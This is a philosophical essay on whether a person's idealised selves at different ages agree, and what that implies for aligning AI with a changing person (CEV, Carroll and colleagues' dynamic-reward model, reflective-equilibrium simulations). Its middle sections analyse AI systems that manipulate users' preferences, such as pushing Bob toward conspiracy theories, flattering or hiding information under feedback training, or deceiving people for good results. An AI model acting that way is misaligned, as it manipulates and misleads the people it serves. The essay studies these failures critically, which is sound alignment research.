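The prediction is about beliefs, so it does not immediately give an AI what it needs. The woman's ideal selves might both believe that family life would be best for her, but at 25 she might still not want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways this can happen. If beliefs about value don't necessarily motivate, people may learn the truth and carry on as before. If such beliefs do motivate, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against what they now care about. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the truth, if there is one, to strike most people as strange. Yudkowsky's formula extrapolates people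 towards who they wish to be, and a 25-year-old may not wish to become someone who would be motivated by a strange truth.

Sharon Street raises a more basic objection. She discusses what she calls *ideally coherent eccentrics*, people with bizarre values who make no factual or logical mistakes, such as a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants others to suffer as much as possible. Realists have to say that such an eccentric is missing something. Street thinks reasons depend on a person's own attitudes, so an eccentric who really is fully coherent isn't missing anything.

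Her best-known example comes from Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that it seems less irrational once we imagine the man in detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell discusses her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) and separates several versions of the case.

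In one version, the man's indifference ends at midnight. On Monday he is happy to schedule an agonising operation for the next day, but when Tuesday arrives he is desperate to cancel it. As Street points out, the stages of his life then conflict with each other, so the too-many-voices problem arises within a single week.

In Street's preferred version, the man, whom she calls Indy, is just as indifferent on Tuesday itself. Something in his constitution lets him feel detached from pain on that day, like a monk walking on hot coals, so he does not suffer from it in the usual way. Chappell replies that this makes Indy look sane only because it changes what the pain is like. He offers Indy a choice between two things a machine can give him, which are the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If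 Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks, he is as irrational as Parfit said.

Chappell's argument relies on the intuition, which most people will share, that the second choice is crazy. Someone who agrees with Street can share it too, and say that it reflects how much *we* care about suffering on every day of the week. So the example doesn't settle whether a fact about value makes the choice wrong.

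The outcome of this dispute matters less for agreement within one life than one might expect. An eccentric who is consistently indifferent to Tuesdays has ideal selves who all agree, whatever we think of their values. So does a Caligula who is cruel from youth to old age. Street's examples therefore count against the claim that rational reflection leads everybody to the same values, but they don't settle whether it leads each person to a stable set of their own. The man who changes at midnight does have conflicting selves. A realist can say that his Monday self makes a mistake, because agony matters on every day. Sobel's Reasons Transfer Principle gives a similar result without realism. The man will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the pain, so he has a reason on Monday to help his later self avoid it.

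If realism is true, the facts about value are the same for everybody, so the argument gives about as much reason to expect agreement between strangers as between the woman and her older self. Her selves are slightly more likely to agree because they notice much the same things. But they are also likely to overlook the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they have found the truth.

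Designers can't make the selves agree by including facts about value in the information they receive unless the designers already know those facts. Otherwise, the extrapolation would have to discover them from wherever the woman starts. If it succeeded, it could in principle settle everything, including whether X, Y or Z is best for her. But a realist may think that exploring, serving a cause and raising a family are good in different ways, and that none is best. Parfit himself thought that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Her ideal selves could then agree on every fact about value and still prefer different futures.

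### What stays the same in a person

An argument from the person's constitution makes fewer assumptions. In Railton's example, Lonnie's informed self wants him to drink clear liquids because he is dehydrated, whatever he thinks of milk. Railton thought that informed wants are generally based on such facts about the person's constitution and circumstances. Much of a person's constitution lasts a lifetime, which suggests a reason to expect their ideal selves to agree. Someone who needs long stretches of solitude at 25 may well need them at 65. Two ideal selves who fully understood the same temperament would base their wants on many of the same facts.

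Hubin anticipated a similar explanation of agreement between people and thought it useless to Smith. If human beings did converge, he wrote, it might be because of their humanity and not their rationality. They may start with similar desires, or naturally tend to seek consensus. Smith needed agreement that held for every conceivable rational being, so agreement that depended on human nature wasn't enough for him, though it could be enough for an AI. If the woman's ideal selves agree because she has had the same easily bored, affectionate nature all her life, the AI can rely on that, even though a creature with a different nature would want something else.

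This is the clearest advantage of agreement within a life over agreement between people, and the first-person character of many desires adds to it. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, argues that such desires are a serious problem for Smith's original claim. Two runners who both want to win a race seem to want the same thing, but each wants an outcome that rules out the other's. If two parents each see their own child drowning and there is only one life preserver, each has a special reason to save their own. Becoming fully rational would not make them forget who they are or whose child is whose.

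Within one life, "I" refers to the same person at every age. If the woman at 45 and the woman at 65 both want their daughter to be safe, they want the same person to be safe. Even selfishness, which divides different people, gives her selves a shared aim. But "now" refers to a different time at each age, so her selves can still conflict. If at every age she wants her present years to be the best of her life, her selves are in much the same position as the runners.

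The argument is also limited because illness, childbirth and age change a person's constitution, and circumstances change even more. A person can also know what would satisfy her without wanting it. At 25 the woman may fully understand that her temperament suits a quiet life, and regard this as a weakness to overcome.

Railton described how wants can move closer to interests over time. When people happen to get something that is good for them, they tend to feel better, and so they come to want it. By 65 the woman has had forty more years of this feedback than she had at 25, but it comes only from the life she has led. She has learned a great deal about how family life suits her and very little about how she would have liked exploring. The extra feedback therefore doesn't give us much reason to expect her informed younger self to move towards her older one. If she had spent those years exploring,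 her older self might be just as confident that exploring was the better choice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that shared human preferences are far too weak to produce the agreement they are looking for. They compare such agreement to two people "picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack". Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it, and what kinds of mind produce it most efficiently. People who care about several things must also decide how to trade them off. They must choose how to reflect, too, including whether to trust an intuition or a simpler theory, and how far to let reflection move them from their present views. The woman's selves would probably agree on more of these choices than two strangers would, but they might not agree on all of them. At 25 she might happily let reflection turn her into someone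 new, while at 65 she might want it to stop much sooner.

Their standard is also much stricter than an AI helping one person would usually need. They want agreement precise enough to secure most of the value that an enormous future could contain, and on their assumptions a small difference in values can lose most of it. Someone planning one woman's next forty years can tolerate small differences, but her case becomes more like theirs as the AI becomes more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with different moral views currently agree that health and wealth are important, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. They expect this agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of both and technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly.

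The woman's three selves are in a similar position. They can all want her to be healthy, solvent and free from pain, since these help with exploration, a cause and a family. They may also agree on something much more specific, such as the friendships and habits that suit her lasting temperament. An AI that could provide only ordinary help might seldom need more than this agreement. But after giving her health and money, it would still have to find out what she wanted them for.

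### What an agent has to want

Smith has replaced his 1994 argument with one about what it is to be an agent, which he developed in papers such as *A Constitutivist Theory of Reasons* (2013) and restated in 2024. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. For example, a parasite is good *as a parasite* if it succeeds in living off its host, though this doesn't make it morally good. Smith argues that agents are such a kind. An agent has desires, forms beliefs about how to satisfy them, and acts on both. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and do it robustly, meaning they would still have done it if things had gone somewhat differently.

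Suppose that what an agent has reason to do depends only on his own desires at the time, once he has made them coherent and learned how to satisfy them. At 25 he has desires about how he should live at 65, but at 65 he may have different ones. If he acts on the earlier desires, he may leave himself unable at 65 to do what he then has reason to do. He could avoid this if his desires at different ages happened to fit together, but then his success over time would be partly luck.

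Two extra desires would make it depend less on luck. The agent could want his future self to be able to learn and to get what he wants. He could also want not to interfere when his future self uses that ability, provided the future self does not interfere with even later selves. Smith builds these desires into the definition of an ideal agent, so anyone who lacks them is open to rational criticism. If an ideal agent lost the desire not to interfere, he would still believe he had a reason not to, and could use self-control to refrain.

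Smith then extends the argument to other people, since they can also get in an agent's way. An ideal agent wants everyone to have these abilities, wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them, and lives among others who want the same. So all ideal agents have at least these desires in common.

Smith's argument is easier to accept about one's own future than about other people. A sceptic may ask why a ruthless person who gets everything he wants, perhaps because he is too strong for anyone to stop, is a worse *agent* than a kind one. It is harder to ask this about someone who ruins her own later life, because the plans that then fail are her own. The argument also covers her future selves without the assumption that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. But if the woman at 25 cares only about what she can do while her present ideals last, she may still deny that success over a whole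 lifetime is the right measure of how good an agent she is.

If the argument works, all the woman's selves, and everyone else's, have a reason to accept the arrangement considered under the first answer, in which each person lives by their own considered view at every age. Her ideal self at 25 would not ask the AI to keep her ignorant or helpless at 65, or to block her later choices just because she disapproves of them at 25. An AI that consulted her ideal self from 65 while she was still 25 would also have to take care not to steer her away from exploring.

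The argument helps much less with choosing a future. It counts somewhat against X, because exploration might kill or disable her and so leave her later selves less able to act, but it does not favour either Y or Z over the other. Smith says the agreement he now defends is more limited than the one he claimed in 1994. Beyond the reasons to help and not to interfere, he thinks people's reasons depend on the desires they happen to have. He no longer considers this a defect, since it leaves people free to decide how to live. Ideal agents, he writes, may lead their lives "in very different ways at earlier and later times".

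Smith also concedes that the argument leaves the content and weight of these reasons extremely vague. This matters in the case of the young Russian nobleman, because whether he should sign away his estates depends on how much each reason weighs. Signing is meant to stop his middle-aged self from acting on desires that nothing has distorted. But it also gives the peasants land with which to run their own lives, and an ideal agent wants everyone to have the means to do that.

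Smith expects further philosophy to remove some of the vagueness, and thinks people will have to remove much of the rest by agreeing on social rules. Neighbours can agree on how much noise counts as interference, but the young nobleman and his older self can't negotiate a rule about promises whose maker no longer holds the beliefs behind them. His wife, a court or the designers of an AI would have to make that rule for them.

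## Fourth answer: no single account exists, and alignment may not need one

Smith's ideal agents agree to help one another and not to interfere, and are otherwise free to live differently at different ages. Someone who accepts this can give up the claim that there is a single account, and say instead that the woman's ideal selves want different futures and no further fact makes one of them right. An AI could still act on the wishes her selves share and leave the rest to her. More radically, its designers could stop treating her wants as a fixed target and ask how an AI should behave towards someone who changes, partly because of the AI.

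### Volition with gaps

Sobel counts it as a failure if a theory does not settle what is good for a person when her ideal selves disagree. But many useful concepts have gaps. Some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and a definition of "bald" that drew the line at an exact number of hairs would be a worse definition. "Good for her" may be similar. If some of her ideal selves recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

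The table of scores shows how incomparable lives differ from equally good ones. Suppose X+ is a life of exploration that every self scores half a point higher than X. If X and Z were equally good for the woman, X+ would be better than Z. But at 25 she still prefers exploration, and at 45 and 65 she still prefers the family life, so X+ and Z remain incomparable. An AI that treated incomparable futures as interchangeable might therefore replace X+ with Z and later replace Z with X, leaving her with a life that all her selves rank below the one she started with. To avoid this, it has to keep track of the options it has already given up.

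CEV allows for such gaps. According to Yudkowsky, the word "coherent" in its name means that an AI run on an extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts of that person's extrapolated volition, not that the whole volition is coherent. If the extrapolation could settle on any of several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable routes open rather than choose one.

The 2004 proposal contains rules for doing this. Where spread is large, meaning the extrapolation could come out in several ways, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It needs more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one, and the narrower the future it steers towards, the more agreement it needs. Yudkowsky wanted it to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If there is an 80% chance that our distant, incomprehensible future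 selves will value cheesecake enormously, he thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way instead of guessing.

### What the three selves agree on

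The simplest way to act only on shared wishes is a *unanimity rule*, under which one future counts as better than another only if every self prefers it. The table below adds two futures, W and N, to the original three. W is the compromise that all three selves preferred to a lottery. In N, an untreated illness leaves her in constant pain from the age of 30. N's scores are negative so that the other futures can keep their original scores.

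| Ideal self from age | X: exploration | Y: public cause | Z: family and quiet | W: compromise | N: illness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5.5 | −5 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5.2 | −5 |
| 65 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 4.8 | −5 |

The rule does not rank any of X, Y and Z above another. At 25 she likes X best of the three, and at 45 she likes it least. She prefers Y to Z at 45, but Z to Y at 65. Even W does not beat any of them, because for each of them, one of her selves prefers it to W. But every self puts N last, so the AI should prevent or treat the illness. This matters a good deal, since much of what ruins people's lives is bad by the standards of all their selves.

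Listening more readily to "no" could mean that one self's objection rules out a future. If each self could reject her least favourite of the original three, the self at 45 would reject X, the self at 65 would reject Y, and the self at 25 would reject Z. Only W would remain, and without such a compromise the AI would have nothing to offer. Yudkowsky's rule is less strict, because it requires little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures and more to rule out a wide one. A single self might be able to veto one dangerous expedition but not every life that includes exploring. However, he gives no thresholds, and the result in this case depends on them.

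Another possibility is to accept any outcome that is good enough. Yudkowsky, for example, was willing to accept any endpoint for humanity that was good to live in. Each endpoint would be best by its own standard, but the AI could first check whether one obviously stood out.

An AI could apply the same test to one person, but it would need to know what her low scores mean. At 45 she gives X a score of 0 because she likes it least of the original three. She might still think it a fine life that she wouldn't choose, or she might think it a wasted one. If all her selves regard X, Y and Z as good lives, the AI can let chance or her mood decide between them without seriously wronging her. If they would accept only futures they score at 4 or more, X, Y and Z each fail with one self, and only W passes. At 25 she thinks comfort would betray everything she stands for, so she probably doesn't regard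 Z as good enough.

### When inaction is also a choice

Some of the woman's options will close while an AI waits for her to decide. If she spends twenty years exploring, she may no longer be able to have children, and her parents may have died. Keeping family life available might mean talking her out of the riskier journeys or preserving her fertility, and at 25 she may want neither. The young Russian nobleman signed away his estates because he wanted to close off an option.

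Waiting for "her" to decide also means letting whichever self is alive at the time decide. People already live this way, and many would defend it as respect for the person. But it favours earlier selves, who choose first and leave later selves with the results. Yudkowsky made a similar point about humanity as a whole: "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

The unanimity rule has the same difficulty in a more exact form. Suppose the AI may intervene only if every self prefers the result to what would have happened without it. If the woman would have drifted into the family life anyway, her self at 65 already has her favourite future and will block every alternative. If she would have gone exploring, her self at 25 will block every alternative. If the three futures were equally likely, as in the lottery, all the selves would prefer W and the AI could bring it about.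 Only the default differs between these cases, and it may depend on how much money her parents had or whom she happened to meet at 24.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about his cautious rules within two days of writing them, because a process that requires wide agreement before anything changes is itself hard to change. He decided that people might want the rules in the world they finally live in, but that the initial dynamic should include them only if they didn't get in the way of finding better ones. He grouped them with another suggestion, that the AI should establish a small set of background rules that everyone can learn, instead of optimising every detail of individual lives. An AI of that kind might never need to rank X, Y and Z, but it would still affect which of them was easiest to reach.

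### A target that the AI can move

An AI that waits for someone to make up her mind will probably talk to her in the meantime, and what it says may change what she wants. The more radical version of the fourth answer starts from this possibility. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we cannot define alignment as satisfying the preferences people express, because a system can do that either by respecting people's agency or by shaping what they come to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Kanwal and Tran as concluding that alignment should be about regulating how AI systems influence the development of human preferences.

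Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) stated the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They began with the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI making choices. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

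In their version, a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, the person's cognitive state θ is part of what changes. It includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the world is in state s, the person is in state θ, and the AI takes action a, then

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability that they move to s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can score well for a person in one state of mind and badly for the same person in another. Describing θ in more detail does not tell the AI whose score to use.

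Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Once they have influenced him, he wants it to show them always. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*. Most readers will side with the natural Bob, but many would side with the later self if the same numbers described a boy who hates piano lessons at first and later can't imagine life without music. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story can make the influence look desirable without altering the mathematics, so the mathematics alone may not determine the right answer.

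### Eight notions of alignment

They compared eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts:

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
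| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and still allows some bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how the person's values develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows some manipulation |
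| Privileged reward | One chosen evaluation | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

Real-time reward gives the AI a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though it seems fair to let each self judge its own time. The first exposure scores −100, because he still hates it, and each later one scores 100, so exposure becomes the better choice within three steps. Carroll and colleagues proved a general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that the AI can cause but not reverse. If the average reward the AI can achieve after the change is higher than the best it can achieve without it, then influencing the person is optimal once the AI plans far enough ahead. They think recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close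 to using real-time reward.

Final reward doesn't count any of the person's earlier views. Carroll and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Since people rate an answer after reading it, training can reward a model for flattering them or hiding information.

Initial reward corresponds to extrapolating from one early moment, except that it uses the person's actual evaluation rather than an ideal one. An AI can still have reason to influence people under this standard, even though a change of mind no longer affects the score, as two cases show. A therapy chatbot that has learned the preferences of a user called Charlie may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Derek, adapted from a case of Parfit's, wants above all to be a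 poet but will hate it once he becomes one. By his initial standard, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is.

A short planning horizon prevents slow, elaborate manipulation, but it also makes an AI ignore long-term harms. An AI that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

ParetoUD is a unanimity rule. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, meaning that the AI's policy must score at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one it can't improve under any reward function without making it worse under another. It may influence the person, but only in ways that none of their possible selves would consider worse than inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Applying the rule also requires a clear idea of what inaction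 would lead to, which is hard to supply for someone who has used an AI since childhood. Carroll and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they advise extra caution wherever the baseline is unclear.

The paper lists CEV under privileged reward. This is partly fair, because CEV also judges everything by one idealised standard, and someone has to choose how to produce it. But the paper's model covers only states of mind that the person could actually reach, whereas an ideal self may have learned more than anyone could in a lifetime. The model's reward functions also score events and can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. So the model can't directly express the kind of wishes CEV relies on, such as the woman's wish at 25 not to become someone who values comfort, or Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred.

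Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple. They show that each of the eight rules can fail, but not how often it would, and they don't prove that every other rule would fail too. But the problems arose even though the AI was assumed to know exactly how a person's evaluations would develop, so predicting those evaluations more accurately would not solve them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can build cautious systems that add value only where it is uncontroversial and may do very little, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose values change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

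### From preferences to a good assistant

A change in preference is easier to deal with when it comes from learning something, because an AI can try to satisfy the preferences the person would have if she were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts this as a partial solution. It fails when even her informed preferences change, through slow drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience, because the new preferences are then in no sense better informed than the old ones.

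They considered adding together the preferences of a person's *time-slices*, the selves that exist at each moment, and saw two objections. One is the problem of how to weight the time-slices. The other is that a person has a practical unity that makes her more than a collection of moments. At 25 she can begin training that makes sense only if she finishes it at 32, and when she finishes, she sees it as her own project rather than a favour to a stranger.

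This is a good reason not to think of her selves as voters sharing a body. The disagreement remains, though, since a single person can also be torn. Being one person may even make the choice harder, because she can't give each self a separate life.

They propose instead giving the AI a role and judging it by that role's standards. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a *good assistant*, which society would have to work out together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several such standards. A good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice instead of pretending to know which is best. It understands that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who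 wants to hurt another person in anger, and might refuse a direct request to do harm.

If the woman asks such an assistant at 25 whether to go exploring, it can describe the dangers, introduce her to people who made each choice, and tell her how her views may change, without combining her scores. Developers could train the assistant on people's judgments of good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much training already works this way, since developers usually ask raters whether a model's answers are helpful or harmless, not what the raters personally want from life.

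How far this replaces CEV depends on what the AI can do. Yudkowsky recommended similar restraint between friends, but different precautions for a machine with a genie's powers. An assistant can leave a decision to the woman because most of the world stays the same while she thinks. A system that could cure ageing or redesign the economy would change her options whatever it did, and a standard of good assistance might not settle which changes it should make.

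### Two proposals from 2026

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They name CEV as a forerunner but don't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. They argue that what helps a child flourish may not help an adult, so an AI should track how its users develop rather than learn their preferences only once. It could keep a long-term memory of someone's goals and give more weight to lasting projects than to passing impulses. It should also leave people more capable. Under one measure they discuss, an AI succeeds when it helps someone finish a task and teaches them to do it without help.

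Laukkonen and colleagues see the danger of paternalism and distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from guidance that others impose. But users also give their agreement at a particular age. The young nobleman would authorise an AI to hold him to his ideals, and in middle age he would withdraw his permission. Laukkonen and colleagues leave to further research when an AI may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to say what flourishing is.

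Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose fixing some of the answers in advance. An AI should aim to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No one's preferences can override these limits, but within them the AI can adapt to different people's values. They criticise CEV for being "volitional all the way down". If a CEV system concluded that people's idealised selves would approve of a well-meant deception, it would deceive them. Under Kazeev and Phan's proposal, the AI may not deceive anyone, whatever the result of an extrapolation.

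They apply this even to lies that have good results. Exaggerated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it, so an AI optimized only for results would learn to exaggerate. They therefore treat honesty as a limit on what the AI may do, whatever the benefits of lying. One objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than popular approval. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, for example, and honesty against what the AI itself represents as true. They concede that choosing such standards is itself part of a tradition.

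Their paper is mainly about disagreement between societies, but the floor would also help with disagreement within a life. An AI could not invent dangers to frighten the woman out of exploring at 25, or tell her comforting lies about her wasted years at 65. Accurate information is useful for almost any goal, so all three of her selves have a reason to want it.

The floor does not help choose between the three futures, because an AI could support any of them honestly, accurately and within the law. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good outcome, and that people can legitimately differ over how to choose between contested goals. If the user's goal is exploration at 25 and family life at 65, competence alone does not determine which outcome the AI should aim for.

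### A standard for good and bad change

A defender of extrapolated volition can reply that all these proposals still need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to allow "normatively acceptable" changes in a person's values. Laukkonen and colleagues count a move from impulsive to reflective desires as progress. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies how people's judgments about who should receive a kidney change. It also separates legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore.

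If the designers or society impose such a standard, the woman may end up living by values she does not share. If the standard comes from her, the AI must again decide which of her selves to ask. And if it comes from what she would think after learning and reflecting, the AI is again extrapolating her volition, this time about which changes to accept.

The reply is right that we still need a standard even if we give up on a single account of what she wants. But the new question is narrower and may have an easier answer. Selves who disagree about how to live could still agree, as under the first answer, that nobody should drug or deceive them. An AI could observe this limit without having a view about which future is best for her.

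Other cases would still divide them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the problem of people whose preferences adapt to oppressive conditions. Suppose the woman gives up exploring at 45 because nobody will pay for an expedition led by a woman, and by 65 she no longer minds. Nobody has deceived or drugged her. Her older self may see this as making peace with life, while her younger self may see it as defeat. When the AI decides whether to mention that a sponsor is now looking for an expedition leader, it has to treat her contentment as one or the other.

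## What a defence of convergence has to prove

Someone who believes that a person's ideal selves agree can answer the case of the sponsor. If the woman's contentment at 65 reflects a sound change of mind, her self at 25 would come to share it after enough reflection. If it is only resignation, her self at 65 would come to recognise that. Either way, both selves would give the AI the same answer. Arguments from facts about value, or from a lasting temperament, give some reason to hope that the selves agree, but they are hard to test until we know exactly what that agreement requires.

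Convergence is the claim that E(25) and E(65) are the same, or nearly the same. We can picture extrapolation as the same round of reflection repeated many times, with each round making a person's values slightly more considered. The claim could then fail in five ways. Her younger and older selves could settle on different values. Her life could change her values in ways that reflection would not have. The result could depend on the order in which she learns things. The two results could agree because of the procedure and not because of her. Or the agreement could be too rough to guide a powerful AI.

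### Settling down is not agreeing

Let v be the weight the woman gives to adventure as against quiet, from 0 (only quiet matters) to 1 (only adventure matters). Suppose that one round of reflection changes v to

F(v) = 0.25 + 0.5v.

Each round halves her distance from 0.5. If v is 0.8 when she is 25 and 0.2 when she is 65, reflection brings both selves to the same place. Now suppose instead that

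F(v) = 3v² − 2v³.

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are. It lowers any value between 0 and 0.5 and raises any value between 0.5 and 1. If v is 0.55 at age 25 and 0.45 at age 65, the two selves start close together, but the younger ends at 1 and the older at 0.

| Rounds of reflection | Gap under the first function (starts 0.8 and 0.2) | Gap under the second function (starts 0.55 and 0.45) |
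|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 1.000 |

Both end points of the second function are *reflectively stable*, meaning that someone who holds those values would keep them on reflection. A defence of convergence therefore has to show more than that each ideal self's values are reflectively stable, because two people, or one person at two ages, can each have stable values and want opposite things.

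Mathematicians know a condition that guarantees a single end point. If there is a number c below 1 such that

|F(v) − F(w)| ≤ c|v − w|

for every pair of starting values v and w, then each round shrinks every disagreement by at least a fixed proportion, and all starting values lead to the same place. The first function meets this condition with c = 0.5. The second does not, because near the middle each round makes small differences about one and a half times as large.

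A defender of agreement within one life has less to prove. Under the second function, everyone who starts above 0.5 ends at 1. If the woman's values stay between 0.6 and 0.9 all her life, her ideal selves agree, even though they disagree with those of a neighbour who starts at 0.3. The defender has to show that her values never cross such a dividing line, which requires knowing roughly where the lines are.

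Reflection might also never settle. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a short online post, notes that a person's moral conclusions might keep shifting among several positions as they reconsider the same arguments. If so, the result of an extrapolation would depend on when someone stopped it.

### Simulating reflection

These two functions are invented, and they show only what could happen. Philosophers have built more realistic models of *reflective equilibrium*, a method that John Rawls made prominent in ethics. In this method, a person starts with judgments about a topic, looks for principles that systematise them, and adjusts each to the other until they fit.

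Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this method into a computer program. In their main example, a simulated agent considers seven sentences, s1 to s7, along with their negations. The sentences have logical connections. If s1 is true, then so are s3, s4 and s5, and s6 is false. If s2 is true, then so are s5, s6 and s7, and s4 is false. The agent has a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles drawn from the same sentences. The program scores each combination by

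Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

*Account* measures how well a theory's implications match the agent's commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles have many implications. *Faithfulness* measures how many of the agent's starting commitments survive. The agent picks the best theory for its current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

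Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops, because there are only finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score. But the same starting point can lead to different end states. In one of their cases, the agent begins by accepting s3 to s7, and two end states tie for the highest score. One is based on s1, so it includes s4 and the negation of s6. The other is based on s2, so it includes s6 and the negation of s4. The program breaks the tie at random. If the agent instead begins by rejecting s6, with everything else unchanged, only the end state based on s1 is best. A person whose values are this finely balanced at 25 could end up with a quite different outlook because of a single opinion.

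Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the same kind of model on a much larger scale, with somewhat different weights. The study used 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical connections among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set, or 26,000 starts in total. It counted an agent as reaching full equilibrium only if no other state scored higher and the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. About half the starts, 13,621, led to at least one such equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 led to exactly one. The other 23% could lead to more than one, depending on how the program broke ties.

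Agents with different starting points converged less often. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of these pairs (27%). Weaker forms of agreement were more common. Two sets of commitments are *compatible* if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it, although 17% of the pairs that were compatible before reflection were no longer compatible afterwards.

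Freivogel also took 30 sets of connections and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. Reflection therefore ruled out most positions, so critics are wrong to say the method can justify anything. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation appeared in another.

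Baumgaertner and Lassiter got a similar result with a different model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Their model guaranteed that each simulated agent would reach an equilibrium, but they still found it surprisingly hard to get a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

These figures don't show how often a real person's ideal selves would agree. Freivogel's sentences have no content, and the agents never talk to each other. The starting points in each pair were random, while a woman at 65 has a great deal in common with herself at 25. This should make agreement more likely, since agents who began with similar commitments tended to end with similar ones. The model also leaves out any lasting temperament that might draw her selves together. But Freivogel notes that a realistic topic can easily involve a hundred sentences, which allows more than 3¹⁰⁰ positions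 and many more opportunities for ties, and he is pessimistic about unique results in such cases.

### Does a life follow the path of reflection?

One life connects the selves at 25 and 65, so they are not arbitrary starting points. If v in the second function is 0.45 when the woman is 25, reflection would take it through 0.34 and 0.17 towards 0. If v has fallen to 0.3 by the time she is 65, her life has moved it in the same direction as reflection would, and E(65) is the same as E(25). If v has risen to 0.48, her life has moved it slightly in the opposite direction, but extrapolating from 65 still ends at 0. If v has risen to 0.55, extrapolation ends at 1. A defence of convergence has to show that real lives seldom contain changes like the one from 0.45 to 0.55.

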